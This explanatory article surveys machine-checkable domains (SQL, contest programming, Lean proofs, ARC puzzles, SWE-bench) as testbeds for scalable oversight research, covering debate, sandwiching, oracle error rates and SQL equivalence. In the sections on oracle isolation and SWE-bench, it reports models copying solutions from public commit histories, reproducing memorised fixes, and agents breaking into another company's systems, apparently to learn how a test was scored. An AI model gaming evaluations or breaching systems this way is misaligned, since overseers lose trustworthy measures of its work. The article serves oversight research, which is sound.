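# Domains with machine-checkable answers as testbeds for scalable oversight research

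## Why do experiments on overseeing AI need answers that can be checked?

Scalable oversight is the study of how a weaker overseer, either a person or a smaller model, can supervise a more capable AI system. During training, developers reward a model for answers that overseers approve, so the model also learns from the overseers' mistakes. Once the system is in use, the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes. In both cases, an overseer who cannot tell a right answer from a convincing one may approve a wrong answer.

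Researchers have proposed many methods to help such an overseer, and all of them are hard to evaluate. Suppose a company gives its reviewers a new procedure for examining a model's reports, and they now approve 90 reports in 100 instead of 70. The procedure may help them recognize good work, or it may make them easier to persuade. The approval rate is consistent with both explanations, and asking the reviewers wouldn't help because their judgment is in doubt. To tell which explanation is right, someone has to know which reports were correct.

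For many tasks, nobody can reliably check a model's answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Experts reliably agree on the answers to crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lack clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise (anyone can say whether a picture contains a bus), but on others human judgment is systematically wrong. On those tasks, human approval does not indicate correctness, and nobody can evaluate a model's performance directly. Developers need oversight methods most for these tasks, but no experiment can score the methods on them.

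Experimenters therefore use tasks whose answers they can determine without the overseer. The ground truth is the answer they treat as correct, and the oracle is the procedure that supplies it, such as a test suite or a proof checker.

### Sandwiching

In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed an influential design of this kind, called "sandwiching". Experimenters choose a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get expert-quality work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then grade the outcome.

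*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a research programme at the AI company Anthropic. Its example is a language model that has absorbed a great deal of medical research, along with outdated studies and uninformed social media posts. People with no medical training try to get the model to give only appropriate medical advice, without asking a clinician or opening a textbook. In an inner loop, they adjust the model until they are convinced that it performs well, and medical experts then review it. In an outer loop, the researchers improve the oversight method and start again. They want a method that works on the first attempt, because no expert will be able to grade a system that outperforms all of them.

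In their own trial, Bowman and colleagues replaced the live experts with multiple-choice questions that already had recorded answers, which made it possible to use machine-checkable tasks. One set of questions came from MMLU, a benchmark built largely from practice exams, and the other from QuALITY, which tests comprehension of stories of about 5,000 words. Participants could chat with the model however they liked. They had five minutes for each QuALITY question, which was too little time to read the story.

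| Percentage of answers correct | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, simplest prompt | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The trial was small, with 100 questions per condition and four participants per task. Each of the two tasks also had a fifth participant, who had beaten the model unaided. The researchers excluded these two people because a sandwiching experiment needs non-experts who know less than the model.

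The stored answers also revealed overconfidence that the participants could not have noticed themselves. Access to the model raised their average confidence on MMLU from 54% to 80%, but when their combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was correct only 81% of the time. Without the answer key, the experiment would have shown that confidence rose, but not that it was too high.

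In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) kept the stored answers but replaced the human non-experts of earlier experiments with weaker language models, which are cheaper and faster. Many experiments now use a strong model, a weak judge and an answer key that the judge never sees.

### Debate, consultancy and weak-to-strong training

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum debate between two equally capable models before a weaker judge. Each model states an answer, the two take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. The proposal relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In one example, the judge can test whether a single number is prime but cannot count all the primes up to an enormous limit. One model, Alice, states a total and splits it into a count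 for each half of the range. If the total is false, at least one of the two counts must also be false, and the other model, Bob, points to a false one. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. Experiments are needed to show whether debate works this well for arguments in ordinary language.

Consultancy is debate without the opponent. In the version used in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge questions a single expert, who must defend the wrong answer half the time. The researchers meant this as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard practice of training models on people's ratings. If the raters cannot distinguish true from false, it trains a model to sound truthful. In a milder variant, open consultancy, the expert chooses which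 answer to defend.

In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, with no argument or judge. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, first trained a small model on true labels and had it label fresh examples. They then trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained the strong model on true labels to set a performance ceiling. Their main measure was the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between the weak model and this ceiling that the strong model closes when trained on the weak model's labels.

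### What experimenters do with the ground truth

The obvious use of checkable answers is to score the judge. Kenton and colleagues ran their protocols on 128 questions from each of nine tasks and counted how often the judge's verdict matched the dataset's answer.

A high score can mislead, though. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with OpenTrust, a deliberately worthless protocol in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was allowed to choose a side on a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time, so a judge who always believed it would have scored above 90%. To test whether a judge can resist wrong answers, experimenters have to supply answers they know are wrong.

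When experimenters know the correct answer, they can instruct a model to defend a wrong one. Sudhir and colleagues rely on this for their measure, the agent score difference, which is log p₁ − log p₀. Here p₁ is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after hearing a model argue for it, and p₀ is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after hearing a model argue for that. If the judge believes the honest model with probability 0.8 and the dishonest one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. A value of zero would mean that the judge is as likely to believe the dishonest model as the honest one. The method assumes that a model told to deceive behaves much like one that deceives unprompted, and experimenters can't confirm this by checking answers.

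Experimenters can also plant an error in good work. *Tampered ML* (2026) does this with machine-learning research proposals, using pairs that differ by one targeted flaw. Leading models missed many of the flaws, and the order of the two proposals affected which one the models chose. These conditions are easier for a judge than real ones, because a real proposal may have several entangled weaknesses and has no clean copy to compare it with.

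Tasks with checkable answers also let developers audit a judge's verdicts before using them to reward a model in training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses programming problems and logic puzzles for this purpose. The kind of error matters as much as the number. Suppose two judges each assess 90 out of 100 answers correctly, but one rejects ten good answers and the other approves ten bad ones. The first withholds some deserved reward, while the second teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable. Both judges have the same accuracy, so an audit has to count false acceptances (approvals of wrong answers) separately.

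### Why the judge must not see the answer

If the judge already knows the answer, an experiment can't measure whether the oversight method helps, so researchers must take care to keep the answer hidden. Michael and colleagues used questions about little-known science fiction stories, so that general knowledge would not help, and let nobody judge more than one question about the same story. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, which could have given them away, so the judge saw neither side's statement until both had arrived. Bowman and colleagues, however, showed participants the correct answer after each question. They found little sign that anyone learned from this feedback, but still listed it as a limitation, because overseers of a real system must decide for themselves when a method has become reliable.

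Researchers can also let the answers influence their methods. Burns and colleagues report that they repeatedly checked their results against the true labels while improving their methods, which could favor methods that suit those particular labels. To guard against this, they kept their largest model and about half of their language tasks out of that process.

If the answer stays hidden, the judge is in the same position as someone facing a question that nobody can check. The judge has only the question, the arguments and whatever tools the experimenters allow. Because the oversight method doesn't use the answer key, it could in principle run unchanged where no key exists. Burns and colleagues argue that experimenters may use true labels to evaluate a method today, even though nobody will have them for tasks that only superhuman models can solve. A checkable task can therefore stand in for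 an uncheckable one if experimenters use the answers only for evaluation. But the results may not carry over, and Sudhir and colleagues concede that the protocols that do well in their tests may do so only where ground truth is available.

### A small shop database

SQL, the language for querying databases, is a good test case because a query can be correct in several senses, and a machine can check some of them. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (2022) used SQL to study how people who cannot program might supervise models that write code.

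A database stores data in tables. Each row records one thing, such as an order, and each column holds one property of it. The schema describes the tables, their columns and the rules the data must obey. Here is a shop's database with three tables.

| Table and columns | Rows |
|---|---|
| customers(id, name) | (1, Ana), (2, Ben) |
| orders(id, customer_id, total) | (10, 1, 40), (11, 1, 25), (12, 2, 30) |
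| payments(id, order_id, amount) | (100, 10, 40), (101, 11, 25), (102, 12, 30) |

The id column is each table's primary key, so no two rows in a table share an id. The customer_id column in orders is a foreign key that holds the id of the customer who placed the order. Likewise, order_id in payments holds the id of an order.

Now someone asks, "How much has each customer spent?" A model might answer with this query:

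```sql
SELECT customers.name, SUM(orders.total)
FROM customers
JOIN orders ON orders.customer_id = customers.id
GROUP BY customers.id, customers.name;
```

The join pairs each customer with each of their orders, which gives two rows for Ana and one for Ben. GROUP BY gathers each customer's rows. SUM is an aggregate, a function that turns many values into one, and here it adds up the totals in each group. The query returns 65 for Ana and 30 for Ben.

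NULL, SQL's marker for a missing value, also causes a lot of trouble. If a clerk enters an order before anyone knows its price, the order's total is NULL. Comparing NULL with anything gives "unknown", and a filter keeps only the rows for which its condition is true. A query for orders with a total above 50 will therefore leave this order out, and so will a query for totals of 50 or less.

### Three ways for a query to be correct

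Another model reads the shop question differently and adds up the payments:

```sql
SELECT customers.name, SUM(payments.amount)
FROM customers
JOIN orders ON orders.customer_id = customers.id
JOIN payments ON payments.order_id = orders.id
GROUP BY customers.id, customers.name;
```

It also returns 65 for Ana and 30 for Ben. If the first query is the reference query, the human-written SQL that a benchmark treats as the right translation, then the second gives the right result on this database. This kind of correctness is called execution match, and a machine can always check it by running both queries and comparing the results.

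But suppose that Ben has paid only 10 of the 30 he owes. The first query still returns 30 for him, and the second now returns 10. Equivalent queries must return the same result on every database that fits the schema, not just on one, so the altered database is a counterexample that proves these two are not equivalent. A machine can sometimes determine whether two queries are equivalent. It can prove that listing customers and orders in the opposite order in the first query changes nothing, and it can find the counterexample above. But no procedure can do this for every pair of queries, because equivalence is undecidable in general.

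Evaluators often compromise by comparing the queries on many databases. In *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020) tested how much this helps by making small edits to reference queries, such as changing "at least 34" to "more than 34". Testing on a single database failed to distinguish 5% of the edited queries from the originals, while testing on 1,000 random databases failed for less than 1%. Some of the edited queries that remained were still correct. One edit replaced "count greater than 1" with "count not equal to 1", which makes no difference when the count is always at least 1. Researchers who create wrong answers by editing correct ones therefore need to check that the edited answers are wrong.

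In the remaining sense, a query is correct if it answers what the asker meant. A sales manager who asks what customers have spent may want the value of their orders, while a bookkeeper asking the same question may want the money received. Neither the database nor the queries can show which is meant. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) found real cases of this in BIRD, a widely used benchmark for turning questions into SQL. One question asks how many male patients tested in certain years and diagnosed with Behçet's disease did not stay in the hospital. The reference query counts examinations and a model's query counts distinct patients, but both return 2 on the benchmark's own database. Either could be right, depending on whether the asker cares about the hospital's workload or the number of people.

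A correct query can even fail an equivalence check if the reference query is wrong. In another case from Klopfenstein and colleagues, the question concerns the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The reference query has an error in its condition and fails to exclude one of the two normal readings. All ten systems tested produced queries that are not equivalent to it.

A machine can never determine on its own what a user meant by a request. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, treat the meaning of a request as the set of input–output pairs that the user intends, and a formula as correct when it admits exactly that set. A solver can compare two formulas because both are written down, but it cannot check either against the intended set, which only the user knows. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*,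 gives the example of an instruction to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One person expects 1, 2, 3, 4 and another expects 1, 3, 4.

Automated checks can still provide evidence about what a user intended. Dai and colleagues had a model formalize each request separately in two formal languages with deliberately different structures, and accepted the result only if a solver proved the two versions equivalent. This raised the proportion of accepted formalizations that were correct by 12.0% on one set of programming tasks and 42.9% on another, compared with the best alternative they tried. To measure this, they had to test the formalizations against reference inputs and outputs and against programs with known bugs.

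## Which domains have machine-checkable answers, and how good are the checks?

Machines can check a strong model's answers in several domains, including SQL. The checks differ in what they verify and how often they are wrong. A domain with an excellent check can still be a poor testbed if the judge finds the problems easy or the models have already seen the solutions.

### What a testbed needs

A domain suits experiments on weak oversight if it has these six properties:

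1. The oracle rarely passes a wrong answer (a false pass) or fails a right one (a false failure).
2. The judge is clearly worse at the task than the model under supervision.
3. Wrong answers look plausible, so catching them takes some skill.
4. A dispute about an answer can shrink to a smaller claim that the judge is able to check, as in the debate about counting primes.
5. The problems and their solutions do not appear in the models' training data.
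6. The models cannot reach the oracle or anything that reveals its verdicts.

Small errors in a check can badly distort a judge's score. Suppose a model writes 600 correct programs and 400 wrong ones, and a test suite passes 15% of the wrong programs and fails 4% of the correct ones. The tests then mislabel 60 wrong programs as correct and 24 correct programs as wrong. A judge who never made a mistake would disagree with the labels on those 84 programs and score 91.6%. Some of this error cancels out when experimenters compare two oversight methods on the same programs, but a method that helps judges find unusual bugs that the tests miss will look worse than it is, because those catches are scored as mistakes.

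Experimenters can estimate the ability gap by having each model attempt the problems alone. Elasky and colleagues did this for the five pairs of models in their debate experiments. They chose the programming problems of CodeContests+ and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 after surveying the available benchmarks and finding that most were either noisily labeled or saturated, meaning that models already solve nearly everything in them.

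| Task | Stronger model | Solved alone | Judge | Solved alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | 60.5% | Opus 4.5 | 28.8% |

The gap on the programming problems is at most 13 percentage points, and a judge who can solve 65% of them unaided is not much like a person supervising superhuman work. The puzzles are closer to that situation, with gaps of 32 and 50 points.

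### What each check establishes

| Domain | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | The program gives acceptable output on every test input, within the time and memory limits | How it behaves on other inputs |
| Repository-level coding | The change passes the tests for the new behavior and breaks no existing tests | Any behavior without a test |
| ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | The answer matches the puzzle author's grid in every cell | Which rule the solver used |
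| Final-answer mathematics | The final number or expression equals the stored answer | Whether the reasoning is sound |
| Chess puzzles | The move matches the stored solution | Whether the solver saw why it works |
| Formal proof in Lean | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement says what its author meant |
| Scientific software | The program's outputs match the software's on hidden inputs, within a tolerance | Other inputs, and whether the software itself is right |
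| SQL | The query matches the reference query on one database (execution match) or on all of them (equivalence) | Whether the reference query answers the question |

### Competitive programming

In a programming contest, a program must produce acceptable output for every input the organizers try. Contest websites keep most of those inputs private, so anyone building a dataset from public problems has to create new ones. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) introduced CodeContests, a large dataset with extra inputs made by altering known ones. The paper estimates that adding these inputs and removing problems with too few tests cut the false positive rate from 62% to 4%.

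But altering inputs blindly can break a problem's rules. For example, a common type of problem asks for an order in which to do a list of tasks, some of which must come before others. If an altered input requires A to precede B and B to precede A, no valid order exists, and a correct program may crash. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked 1.18 million of the generated test cases and found that only 67.1% obeyed their problems' rules. CodeContests also had no way of recognizing alternative correct answers, such as a different valid order of tasks. On more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems that Wang and colleagues examined, the CodeContests tests rejected at least 90% of correct submissions.

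Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the tests. For each problem, one language model writes a program that generates inputs, including some designed to expose likely mistakes. Another model writes a program that checks whether the inputs obey the problem's rules, and any violations go back to the first model for correction. When a problem has several acceptable outputs, a third program, the checker, determines whether an output is one of them. To evaluate the new tests, Wang and colleagues ran them on 1.72 million contest submissions already labeled correct or incorrect. The new tests were accurate on both kinds of submission for nearly twice as many problems as the old tests.

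Test suites still miss many bugs. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a system that reads a wrong program and constructs an input to make it fail. They compared five test suites on 2,000 problems, half with a single correct output and half that needed a special checker. The table below shows three of the suites, with ranges that cover both halves.

| Tests | Wrong submissions passed | Correct submissions failed |
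|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 22–24% | 1–15% |
| CodeContests+ | 14–16% | 3–4% |
| CodeContests+ with targeted inputs | about 4% | about 4% |

Shi and colleagues removed rule-breaking inputs before measuring and used their own improved checkers, so the older suites failed fewer correct submissions in their tests than they would in ordinary use. *CodeContests-O* (2026) reports different error rates for CodeContests+, whose largest version failed more than 10% of correct submissions and passed about 11% of wrong ones. CodeContests+ therefore has no settled error rate, and experimenters who use it as an oracle would do better to measure the rate on the programs in their own experiments.

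Those programs come from models, whereas the published rates were measured on human contestants' programs. Shi and colleagues also tested models, and adding the targeted inputs lowered their solve rates by 1.7 to 3.5 percentage points. The best model, DeepSeek V3.2, dropped from 83.3% to 81.6%, which implies that about 9% of its wrong programs had passed the original tests. Experts can build tighter tests on a smaller scale. *AetherCode* (2025) combined generated inputs with expert curation, and its tests correctly classified every solution its builders had collected, though the tests could still miss a new kind of bug.

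Programming does well on the fourth property. A critic who says a program is wrong can supply an input that breaks it. If the input is small, the judge can run the program and work out the right output by hand, without understanding the algorithm. Finding such an input takes far more ability than checking it. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.8% of the wrong submissions it attacked with lengthy reasoning and 23.8% without it.

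### Repository-level coding

SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can fix reported problems in real open-source projects. Each of its 500 tasks comes from an issue that the project's developers already resolved. A set of tests checks the model's fix. Some tests fail until the issue is fixed, while others confirm that the rest of the software still works. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, after software engineers screened 1,699 candidate tasks. It stopped using the benchmark in February 2026.

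OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives as one reason that the tests rejected correct solutions. Engineers audited 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. One test for the code-checking tool Pylint imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests required features that the description left out. For example, a task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests cover three. Because OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, the audit gives little information about false passes in the rest of the benchmark.

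The other reason was that models had been trained on the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of the original fix for some tasks, and in one case Gemini did so given only the task's ID. Leaked solutions undermine an oversight experiment because the strong model may have memorized the fix instead of working it out, and a judge that has also memorized it doesn't need the arguments.

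OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. This time the auditors also looked for false passes. Human reviewers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of tasks was tests too weak to catch incomplete fixes, while an AI-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%. Models had meanwhile reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, that pass rate means at least a tenth of all tasks are both broken and passed, and a pass on those tasks is poor evidence of a correct fix.

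Both benchmarks reuse tests that developers wrote to confirm one particular change. Those developers had no reason to define every acceptable solution, as an oracle must.

### Puzzles, final answers and chess moves

An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, typically three, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The checker compares the result with the puzzle author's answer cell by cell, and the solver gets two attempts. Random guessing is very unlikely to succeed because a grid can have up to 900 cells, each with ten possible values.

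A puzzle's examples could in principle fit more than one rule, and then the oracle might mark a reasonable answer wrong. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that for every puzzle, at least two members of the public found the answer independently, which is good evidence that this problem is rare. But if untrained people can solve the puzzles, a person is a poor stand-in for an overseer less capable than the AI, and experimenters have to use a weak model as the judge. The judge does have a simple check, since a proposed rule must be wrong if it fails to reproduce even one of the example grids.

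The ARC competition's organizers keep some puzzles private, but models may now have trained on similar ones. Chollet and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle as rows of numbers, without mentioning ARC or colors. Its reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match ARC's color code. They conclude that ARC data is well represented in the model's training data, though they can't tell how much this helps the model.

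Final-answer mathematics has a similarly simple oracle, which compares a number or expression with a stored answer. The oracle doesn't check the reasoning, so a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning will pass. Experimenters can therefore score a judge more reliably if they ask only whether the final answer is right, rather than whether the solution is sound.

Chess puzzles, which Burns and colleagues used in weak-to-strong training, come with a stored best move. If the move forces checkmate, a computer can prove it by searching every reply. In other positions, the stored move is usually based on a chess engine's evaluation, which is far more reliable than a human's but isn't a proof. A solver who found a different winning move would be marked wrong, so puzzle makers need to exclude positions that have more than one. The ability gap between overseer and model is unusually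 easy to adjust in chess because players and programs of every strength exist. A judge can also test a claim about a position by playing out the moves.

### Formal proof in Lean

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms and definitions in use. False passes are very rare, as long as someone confirms that the file adds no axioms and leaves no step marked as unproved.

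A rejection from Lean is much less informative than an acceptance. Lean will reject a correct argument if it skips a step that the software can't fill in. A failed proof also doesn't show that the theorem is false, which requires a proof of its negation. An experimenter who needs statements known to be false should therefore use ones whose negations have been proved in Lean, and leave out statements that merely lack a proof.

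Lean also can't check whether a theorem is the one its author had in mind. Its main mathematical library defines division by zero to give zero, so "1/0 = 0" is a theorem there. Subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgets these conventions may state something they didn't intend and then get a valid proof of it. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any statement can be proved from them.

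Even so, Lean can supply ground truth for work that almost no human could judge. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof dates from October 18, and a Lean version existed the next day. OpenAI published both later that month, as it describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Few people have the training to assess the written proof, but they don't have to, because Lean's kernel has checked the formal version. Specialists still need to confirm that the formal statement and its definitions express the conjecture, which is normally a far smaller job than checking the proof.

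In an oversight experiment, researchers could give weaker judges the written version of a proof like this, with an error planted in some copies, and see which judges notice. Lean's check would make the researchers certain that the theorem is true, but it wouldn't cover each sentence of the written proof, which may contain errors that the formal version does not. To be certain that a planted error is in fact an error, they would have to connect it to a formal step that Lean can show to be false.

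### Scientific software and SQL

Existing software can also supply the correct answers. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (Li, Shi et al., 2026), a model sees some inputs and outputs of a scientific program and must write a program that behaves the same way. In one task, the original software designs a box with a snap-on lid. The model sees the design for a box 16 mm high, and its program must also produce the right geometry for a height of 21 mm. The collection contains 3,000 such tasks from fields including engineering simulation, molecular science and earth science.

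The oracle runs the new program on hidden inputs and compares its outputs with the original's. It requires exact matches for categories, allows small differences in numbers and uses special comparisons for shapes. The program passes only if it agrees on every hidden input. Li and colleagues also tested the oracle, keeping a task only if the original software passed and three crude strategies for replaying the visible outputs failed. In a blinded review of 200 cases, human reviewers agreed with the oracle's verdict 98.0% of the time.

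This is strong evidence that the comparison works, but it doesn't show that the software is scientifically accurate. A simulation may rest on a bad physical model, and a program that copies it faithfully will still pass. There may also be subtler false failures, because a handful of examples won't always determine what the software does with other inputs. A model may then fail for lack of information rather than ability.

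In SQL, too, the simplest check is to run the answer on test data. Zhong, Yu and Klein tried this on reference queries with small edits and found a false-pass rate of 5% on a single database. That compares well with the contest suites, but small edits may not resemble the mistakes that models make. Equivalence proofs and counterexample databases are stronger evidence where a tool can find them, and a judge can often read a counterexample of two or three rows quickly.

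SQL has other advantages as a testbed. Wrong queries often return believable results, so experimenters don't have to work to make the errors plausible. Many people who depend on databases can't write SQL, so they can serve as judges who are less skilled than the model. Researchers can also invent a schema and fill it with new data, so that no model has seen the problem before. The main weakness is that a person has to write the reference query and may get it wrong.

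### Keeping the oracle out of reach

Even an accurate check is unreliable if the model can read the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' public commit histories. More capable agents may go further. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR found that agents that had broken into another company's systems during a test seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

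Experimenters therefore need to separate the oracle from the models' working environment. Li and colleagues withhold the original program, the hidden inputs and outputs, and the oracle's internal state, and add checks for shortcuts. In a SQL experiment, the equivalent precaution would be to store the reference query and the scoring databases on a machine that neither the model nor the judge can access. A model that needs to run queries while it works should have a different database from the one used for scoring. Otherwise it could adjust a wrong query until the result looked right. Repeated pass-or-fail feedback creates the same risk, even if the model never sees the answer key.

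### Which benchmarks still have headroom

A benchmark can become too easy for the models to be useful, even with a perfect, isolated oracle. If only the strong model has mastered the problems, experimenters can still instruct it to defend wrong answers. Once the weak model can solve them too, it is no longer a weak overseer, and experimenters need a weaker judge or harder problems.

ARC-AGI-2 went from hard to nearly solved in about a year. The winning entry in the 2025 competition scored 24.03% on the private puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the results released on December 4, 2026, the winner scored 91.25% and four teams exceeded 85%. A high score doesn't require huge resources either. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard using an openly available model, four mid-range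 graphics cards and twelve hours of computing. These are elaborate systems built for the competition, and a small model answering on its own may still do badly. ARC-AGI-2 can therefore still test deliberately weak judges, but experimenters should measure the gap between the two models again for every new pair.

Its successor, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in September 2026 under the standard test conditions. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% by December, though only with a special set-up. SWE-Bench Pro also has little room left for higher scores, since the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

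Models have much more room to improve on the scientific software tasks. Qwen3.8-Max solved 22.8% of them on its first attempt and 27.9% within three attempts. Li and colleagues ran only that model on the full collection, so stronger models may already do better, and the low scores may partly reflect the limited examples.

A domain can remain useful after its existing benchmarks become too easy, provided that experimenters can keep making harder problems and still check the answers. Mathematicians will not run out of theorems to state in Lean. In SQL, experimenters can make problems harder by adding tables, nesting queries or including more missing values, but these changes also make it harder to check whether two queries are equivalent.

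## When can it be decided that two SQL queries are equivalent?

No program can decide equivalence for every pair of SQL queries, but a program can decide it for every pair in some useful classes of simpler queries.

### Why no program can decide every case

The core of SQL is relational algebra, a small set of operations for selecting rows, keeping some of the columns, joining tables, and taking unions and differences. *Optimal Implementation of Conjunctive Queries in Relational Data Bases* (Chandra and Merlin, 1977) proves that any query written with these operations can be translated into first-order logic, and vice versa. First-order logic builds statements with "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is". A statement in this language, such as "every order has a payment", is called a sentence, and it is true of some databases and false of others.

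A sentence is satisfiable if some finite database makes it true. In 1950, Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no procedure can decide this for every sentence. The proof in the University of Washington's *Finite Model Theory* (2025) uses Turing machines, which are simplified computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. Alan Turing had already shown that no procedure can decide for every such machine whether it ever stops.

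The proof stores a machine's run in tables. They list the symbol in each cell of the tape at each moment, along with the machine's position and state. For any given machine, one can then write a sentence that combines four requirements:

- At every moment, each cell holds exactly one symbol, and the machine has one position and one state.
- At the first moment, the tape is blank and the machine is in its starting state.
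- Each later moment follows from the previous one by one of the machine's rules, such as "in state 5, on reading 1, write 0, move left and enter state 3".
- At the last moment, the machine is in a stopping state.

Only a database that contains a complete run of the machine can make this sentence true, and such a database exists exactly when the machine stops. A procedure that decided satisfiability would therefore also decide whether any given machine stops, which no procedure can do.

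It takes one more step to get from satisfiability to queries. Take any sentence φ and a table R that φ doesn't mention. Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2012) define two queries, which look like this in SQL:

```sql
-- Conditional query
SELECT x FROM R WHERE <φ is true>;

-- Empty query
SELECT x FROM R WHERE x <> x;
```

The empty query never returns anything, because no value differs from itself. The conditional query returns the contents of R if φ is true of the database, and nothing otherwise. If φ is satisfiable, we can take a database that makes it true and put a row in R, and the two queries will differ on that database. If φ is not satisfiable, both queries return nothing on every database, so they are equivalent. A program that could decide equivalence for every pair of queries could therefore decide satisfiability too. SQL can express φ with EXISTS and NOT EXISTS,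 so the result holds for SQL.

There is also no general rule for when to stop looking for a counterexample. If we could compute, from the text of any two queries, an upper bound on the size of their smallest counterexample, a program could try every database up to that size and decide equivalence, which we have just seen is impossible. The smallest counterexample can be very large. If a machine stops after a billion steps, any database that separates its two queries has to contain all billion steps.

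### What undecidability leaves open

Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every pair of queries, but many pairs are easy to settle. If two queries differ, a program that tries databases in order of size will eventually find one on which they return different results. *Static Analysis and Optimization*, a chapter of Abiteboul, Hull and Vianu's textbook on database theory, uses the same kind of search to show that a program can confirm that a query is satisfiable but can't decide satisfiability in general.

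If the queries are equivalent, the search for a counterexample never ends, and someone has to find a proof instead. The University of Washington lecture shows that no system of axioms can prove every sentence that is true of all finite databases, so any proof tool will miss some equivalent pairs. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bound to be Complete* that this is why some checkers look for proofs and others for counterexamples.

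Whether equivalence is decidable also depends on what the queries may contain. The construction above relied heavily on "not" and "for every", and the problem becomes much easier without them.

### A worked homomorphism

A conjunctive query takes rows from one or more tables, requires some columns to equal each other or fixed values, and returns some of the columns. In SQL, it is a plain SELECT, FROM and WHERE block whose conditions are equalities joined by AND. Chandra and Merlin note that many of the queries people ask in practice have this form. One of their examples uses a table of sales, with columns for department and item, to list the departments that sell both pens and pencils. Here it is with two variations:

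```sql
-- Pens
SELECT DISTINCT a.department
FROM sales a
WHERE a.item = 'pen';

-- Pens and anything
SELECT DISTINCT a.department
FROM sales a, sales b
WHERE a.item = 'pen' AND b.department = a.department;

-- Pens and pencils
SELECT DISTINCT a.department
FROM sales a, sales b
WHERE a.item = 'pen' AND b.item = 'pencil'
  AND b.department = a.department;
```

DISTINCT removes duplicate rows from the result. Each query returns a department, d, whenever the table contains a certain pattern of rows:

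| Query | Pattern |
|---|---|
| Pens | (d, pen) |
| Pens and anything | (d, pen), (d, x) |
| Pens and pencils | (d, pen), (d, pencil) |

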